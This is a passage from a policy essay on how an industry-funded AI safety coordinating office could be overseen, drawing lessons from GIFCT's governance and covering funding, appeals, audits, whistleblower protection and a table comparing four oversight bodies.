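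The office should also limit what members learn about each other. It can tell them about a software flaw, how to fix it and how to test the fix. It shouldn't share members' release dates, prices, customers, or plans for training runs and computing power. Members could still register their planned training dates with the office, as long as its staff keep those dates confidential and an antitrust lawyer checks what the office sends to members.

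Finally, each developer should decide for itself whether to pause. The executive would send a recommendation to one developer, which would record its own reasons for following or rejecting it without asking what its rivals plan to do. Waiting is often worthwhile for a developer only if its rivals wait too, but under this design it could not ask them to promise that. A binding limit on pace would require a statute or an agreement under the Defense Production Act.

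## Who oversees the office and how

An executive who reads every member's confidential reports and alone decides which company to investigate has a lot of power, so someone has to check how the executive uses it.

### Overseers who want different things

The office could answer to its members, an independent board, a regulator, a legislature, the courts or the public. Members pay for the office and want it to guard their secrets and treat them no worse than their rivals. Independent directors should care most about the purposes in its founding documents. A regulator will want evidence it can use, and legislators will want answers, mostly after something has gone wrong. Courts consider only whether the office has broken a law or a contract. The public knows less than any of the others about what the office does, even though it has the most to lose.

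An executive can play these groups off against each other. If the directors think the office is too lenient, the executive can tell them that members would resign under stricter rules. If members think it is too strict, the executive can blame the regulator. This works especially well when several overseers have to agree on a sanction. For example, if dismissing the executive requires the consent of both the independent directors and a majority of members, the executive has to keep only one of them happy.

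Giving overseers vetoes over the office's own decisions can paralyse it. If five overseers can each veto a critical finding, and each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, about 67% of critical findings will be blocked. Staff would soon learn to propose only findings that no overseer would veto.

It makes sense to let many people question the office but give only one overseer the final say on each type of decision. The overseers should also meet at least once a year without the executive and compare what the executive has told each of them.

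### A counter-terrorism forum run by technology companies

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is probably the closest parallel outside AI, because competing technology companies fund and govern it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. Its best-known tool is a shared database of "hashes", which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one company adds a hash, the others can find copies on their own platforms and decide whether to remove them. In June 2020, GIFCT announced its first full-time executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, and the first members of an Independent Advisory Committee (GIFCT, 2020).

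GIFCT's founding companies held every vote on its board, which critics thought gave them too much power over online speech. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) warned of "unaccountable content cartels" but also looked for ways to make such cooperation acceptable. Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, called GIFCT's database a "totally opaque, really powerful system" that applies rules that aren't law (quoted by Stanford CIS in *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*).

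If a company wrongly adds a video that a human-rights group filmed to document a bombing to a shared list, other platforms may delete it as well, and the group may never learn why. In slides from 2021, Douek listed the lack of any remedy for mistakes among her main concerns.

The advisory committee was supposed to bring in outsiders, but some of the best-qualified ones chose not to join. In July 2020, CDT (2020), a digital-rights organisation, and Human Rights Watch (2020) published a joint letter in which non-governmental groups said they hadn't applied because taking part would create "the perception of input" without addressing their concerns. An earlier letter, published by APC, a network of internet-rights groups, objected to serving alongside governments because some groups received money from those governments and others feared surveillance or reprisals.

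GIFCT then commissioned an assessment of its effects on human rights from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. BSR kept editorial control, and GIFCT published the result in full with a response from Rasmussen, according to GIFCT's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021). Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), in *Human Rights Assessment*, concluded that a board of four founding companies was "not a sustainable model". They recommended that:

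- the advisers make formal recommendations, the board reply formally, and GIFCT publish both;
- GIFCT publish the minutes of board and committee meetings, with redactions where necessary;
- the advisers publish their own yearly statement on GIFCT's work;
- GIFCT consider, after two years, giving half the board's votes to civil society and academics.

The first annual report by GIFCT's advisers, *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), shows how much they still depended on the board's goodwill. They complained that nobody had consulted them about the choice of a new executive director "despite repeated requests". They often couldn't tell which advice the board had accepted, and they had no part in some important decisions, including which companies to admit. Civil-society members lost motivation when the board was slow to answer, while government members stayed active. Participation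 in an advisory committee can therefore shift towards governments even when its membership rules stay the same.

GIFCT did act on some of the advice. The advisers credited it with improving its working groups and adding members, and they admitted that some of their advice had been late. But the committee's chair acknowledged in GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) that the board could ignore the committee's advice as long as it gave reasons.

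The board has changed more slowly. In 2023 the Sunday Times reported that GIFCT members thought the board seat held by X, formerly Twitter, was damaging the forum's credibility because of Hamas content on the platform (relayed in BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk’s X membership threatens its credibility*). X later left, which reduced the board to Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, although new bylaws allowed five to seven members. In December 2025 the wider membership elected Discord and Twitch to board seats for 2026. GIFCT (2025) linked this to BSR's advice to expand the board. But BSR's main suggestion had been to consider giving votes to people outside the industry, and more than four years later companies still hold every vote (GIFCT, *Governance*). Twitch belongs to Amazon, so it isn't an obvious representative of small platforms.

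In Bovens's terms, GIFCT's advisers can ask questions and pass judgement, but any consequences depend almost entirely on the companies they judge. A coordinating office for AI needs stronger oversight tools, though each has drawbacks.

### Seats, money and published reasons

Public seats on the board stop companies from outvoting everyone else, but only if the public directors stay independent. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests gradually change and pull the board away from public priorities.

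Some of the people BSR interviewed thought board seats would weaken civil society. A group that has voted for a decision can't easily attack it afterwards, and its director may start to value the seat. This is a good reason to recruit public directors as individuals and keep campaigning groups off the board, so they can criticise freely, but the office then loses some of those groups' knowledge.

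Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. Allison-Hope and colleagues advised GIFCT against having governments on its board, partly out of concern that some might use the forum to restrict speech. In an AI office, governments could attend as non-voting observers. They would hear about dangers early, but a government that buys models and regulates their developers wouldn't help decide which developers the office should criticise.

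Overseers need money and staff too. Under its current rules, GIFCT (2026) pays the committee's chair, who sits on the board without a vote. It also employs the committee's secretariat, which the chair helps to manage. Paying overseers is sensible, because unpaid volunteers from small organisations have trouble keeping up with government officials who attend as part of their job. But the people under scrutiny shouldn't control the overseers' pay. An AI office could put several years of this pay in a separate account that only the independent directors can use.

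Members can also pressure the office itself by withholding money. GIFCT, for example, charges its members annual dues. Suppose six developers each pay an AI office $10 million a year, and one threatens to stop after a critical finding. The office would stand to lose a sixth of its budget. If every member had paid three years' fees in advance, the threat would have little immediate effect. But an office with a guaranteed income can waste it, so the independent directors should approve each year's budget and return what the office doesn't need.

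Guaranteed funding is of limited use if a developer can still refuse access to its models. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore put funding and access to models, including internal ones, in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. They would also let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but use only non-industry money to write the definitions of "safe" and "tested". They cite credit-rating agencies as a warning, because before the 2008 financial crisis these agencies took payment from the issuers whose securities they rated.

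Neutral funding would be hard to find. Government grants come with political pressure, and a foundation may hold shares in a developer. A compulsory levy on developers would solve part of the problem, but it requires a statute. Without one, the best option is probably a mix of funding from foundations and several governments, with a cap on each funder's contribution.

If the office and its board have to publish their reasons, they cannot silently ignore objections. GIFCT's board now has to reply formally to its advisers' recommendations, and the board and advisers exchange summaries of their minutes. An AI office should publish its reasons unless this would reveal a vulnerability or a trade secret, and should give the independent directors the full version. Writing these explanations takes staff time, and lawyers may turn them all into boilerplate. One way to reduce that risk is to make the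 board answer specific questions, such as what evidence would have changed its decision.

### Appeals, outside audits and whistleblowers

An appeal can correct a mistaken decision that an annual report could only acknowledge. Non-members should also have the right to appeal, because the office's testing standard could shut a small developer out of government contracts even if it never joined. Rich companies could use appeals to delay findings. To limit this, urgent recommendations could stay in force while an arbitrator considers them, and a large company that loses could pay the costs.

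An outside audit of the office can uncover neglect that nobody appeals against. If an executive drops an investigation into a member, that member has no reason to object. An auditor could draw 20 closed investigations at random and compare the evidence with the written reasons for closing them. If the executive had wrongly closed one case in ten, the auditor would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. The audit costs money and gives another group of people access to developers' secrets. It also needs an independent client. GIFCT deserves credit for publishing BSR's assessment in full, but it had commissioned and paid for the assessment and could choose which recommendations to follow. An AI office's independent directors should choose the auditor, and the board should have to answer each recommendation by a deadline.

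Some failures come to light only if an employee reports them, and reporting can be dangerous for the employee. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers posted that the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself*. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the two sides haven't agreed to let any independent person see the evidence.

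California's SB 53 protects developers' safety staff when they report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That protection doesn't extend to reports made to a private coordinating office, so members would have to promise by contract not to punish or sue employees who give the office information about safety. The office's own staff would need similar protection, including the right to go to the outside auditor if they believe a director is involved in the problem.

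Some reports will be mistaken, and a few people may use the channel to pass a competitor's secrets to someone they know in the office. The protection should therefore cover reports made through a secure channel that records who opens them. Members will still worry about leaks, and some may restrict what their employees can see, which would make it harder for those employees to notice problems.

### The case against industry control

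The larger SAFA's founders are than their rivals, the more likely they are to choose tests that are too expensive for those rivals. A $5 million testing programme takes 1% of the revenue of a developer with sales of $500 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion. The larger company may honestly consider the programme cheap. If only large companies are on the board, no board member will have had to choose between paying for tests and paying engineers.

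Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, face a different obstacle. If the office requires every developer to monitor how customers use its models and cut off anyone planning an attack, a company that runs its models on its own servers can comply, but an open-weight developer can't, because its users run their own copies. The lack of monitoring is a real safety concern, but this rule would also exclude a harmless open model. A fairer rule would specify the result, for example that a skilled attacker with $10,000 can't get useful help with a biological weapon, and let each developer show how it meets that test.

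Excluding companies also leaves gaps in safety. GIFCT's advisers wanted it to admit more small and high-risk platforms, which often lack the staff to deal with terrorist content and would gain most from shared tools. It added members in 2024, but many were subsidiaries, and the advisers thought that some high-risk platforms might not want to join. But admitting a company with a bad reputation can discredit the other members, as X's seat on the board shows. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggested different categories of membership and a power to expel companies. An AI office could similarly charge small developers less and give them engineering help, while holding any model with dangerous capabilities to the same standard.

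The strongest objection to independent oversight is that the industry has the experts. Nguyen and colleagues accept that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, and they want those companies to lend engineers to build testing tools. An independent board without that expertise may approve a useless test. Outsiders can also be slow. GIFCT's advisers asked for documents a month ahead when the board wanted a written report, which would be far too long if a model had just broken into a hospital's network.

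David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, argues from the speed of development that the White House Accord is "no substitute for hard law." He told the Associated Press, in an article carried by the Los Angeles Times, that new generations of models now arrive within weeks and that the Accord leaves companies so much freedom that it cannot replace legislation. If models change that fast, companies need to act quickly, but the effects of a bad decision also spread quickly.

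The need for expertise is a good reason for the office to borrow engineers, but it doesn't justify letting their employers choose the executive, control the budget or decide which findings to publish. The nuclear operators' institute found serious problems at Peach Bottom years before the shutdown, but it took a government regulator to close the plant. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC and now co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the AP that self-regulation has consistently failed, which is too sweeping given the institute's early findings.

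Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that civil society and governments should take part in the standards body that AI executives proposed to G7 leaders in June. It also argues that the results must be enforceable and that standards should cover market behaviour, such as whether smaller companies can get the computing power they need. (Google and Meta are among Brookings' donors.) The paper's models are Basel III and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries. The blacklist is the better example, because many large economies missed their Basel III deadlines. It works because banks avoid dealing with listed countries, so an AI office would need customers or governments to react similarly to its findings.

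### Comparing four bodies

The following table compares the Frontier Model Forum, SAFA, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) and a statutory self-regulator modelled on FINRA. A court can order any of the first three to hand over records in a lawsuit, though the White House may claim that some of SIF's records are privileged. SAFA's entries are the most uncertain because its founders haven't published its rules. Only the self-regulator has an outside supervisor that the industry doesn't control and that has a routine right to see its files and change its decisions.

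| Body | Who can question it? | Who can obtain its records? | Who can overturn its decisions? | Who can remove its head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its operating board of member companies | The operating board; courts in a lawsuit | The operating board | Presumably the operating board |
| SAFA as planned | Probably its three founders | Probably the founders; courts in a lawsuit | Probably the founders; a court if a decision is unlawful | Not disclosed |
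| Super Intelligence Force | The president and his chief of staff; Congress can call witnesses | The president; Congress can issue subpoenas, which the White House may resist | The president; courts can review legally binding actions by the agencies involved | The president |
| Statutory self-regulator | Its board, the supervising agency and Congress | The agency by right; Congress by subpoena | The agency, then a federal appeals court | Its board; the agency, after a hearing, for serious misconduct or failure to enforce the rules |
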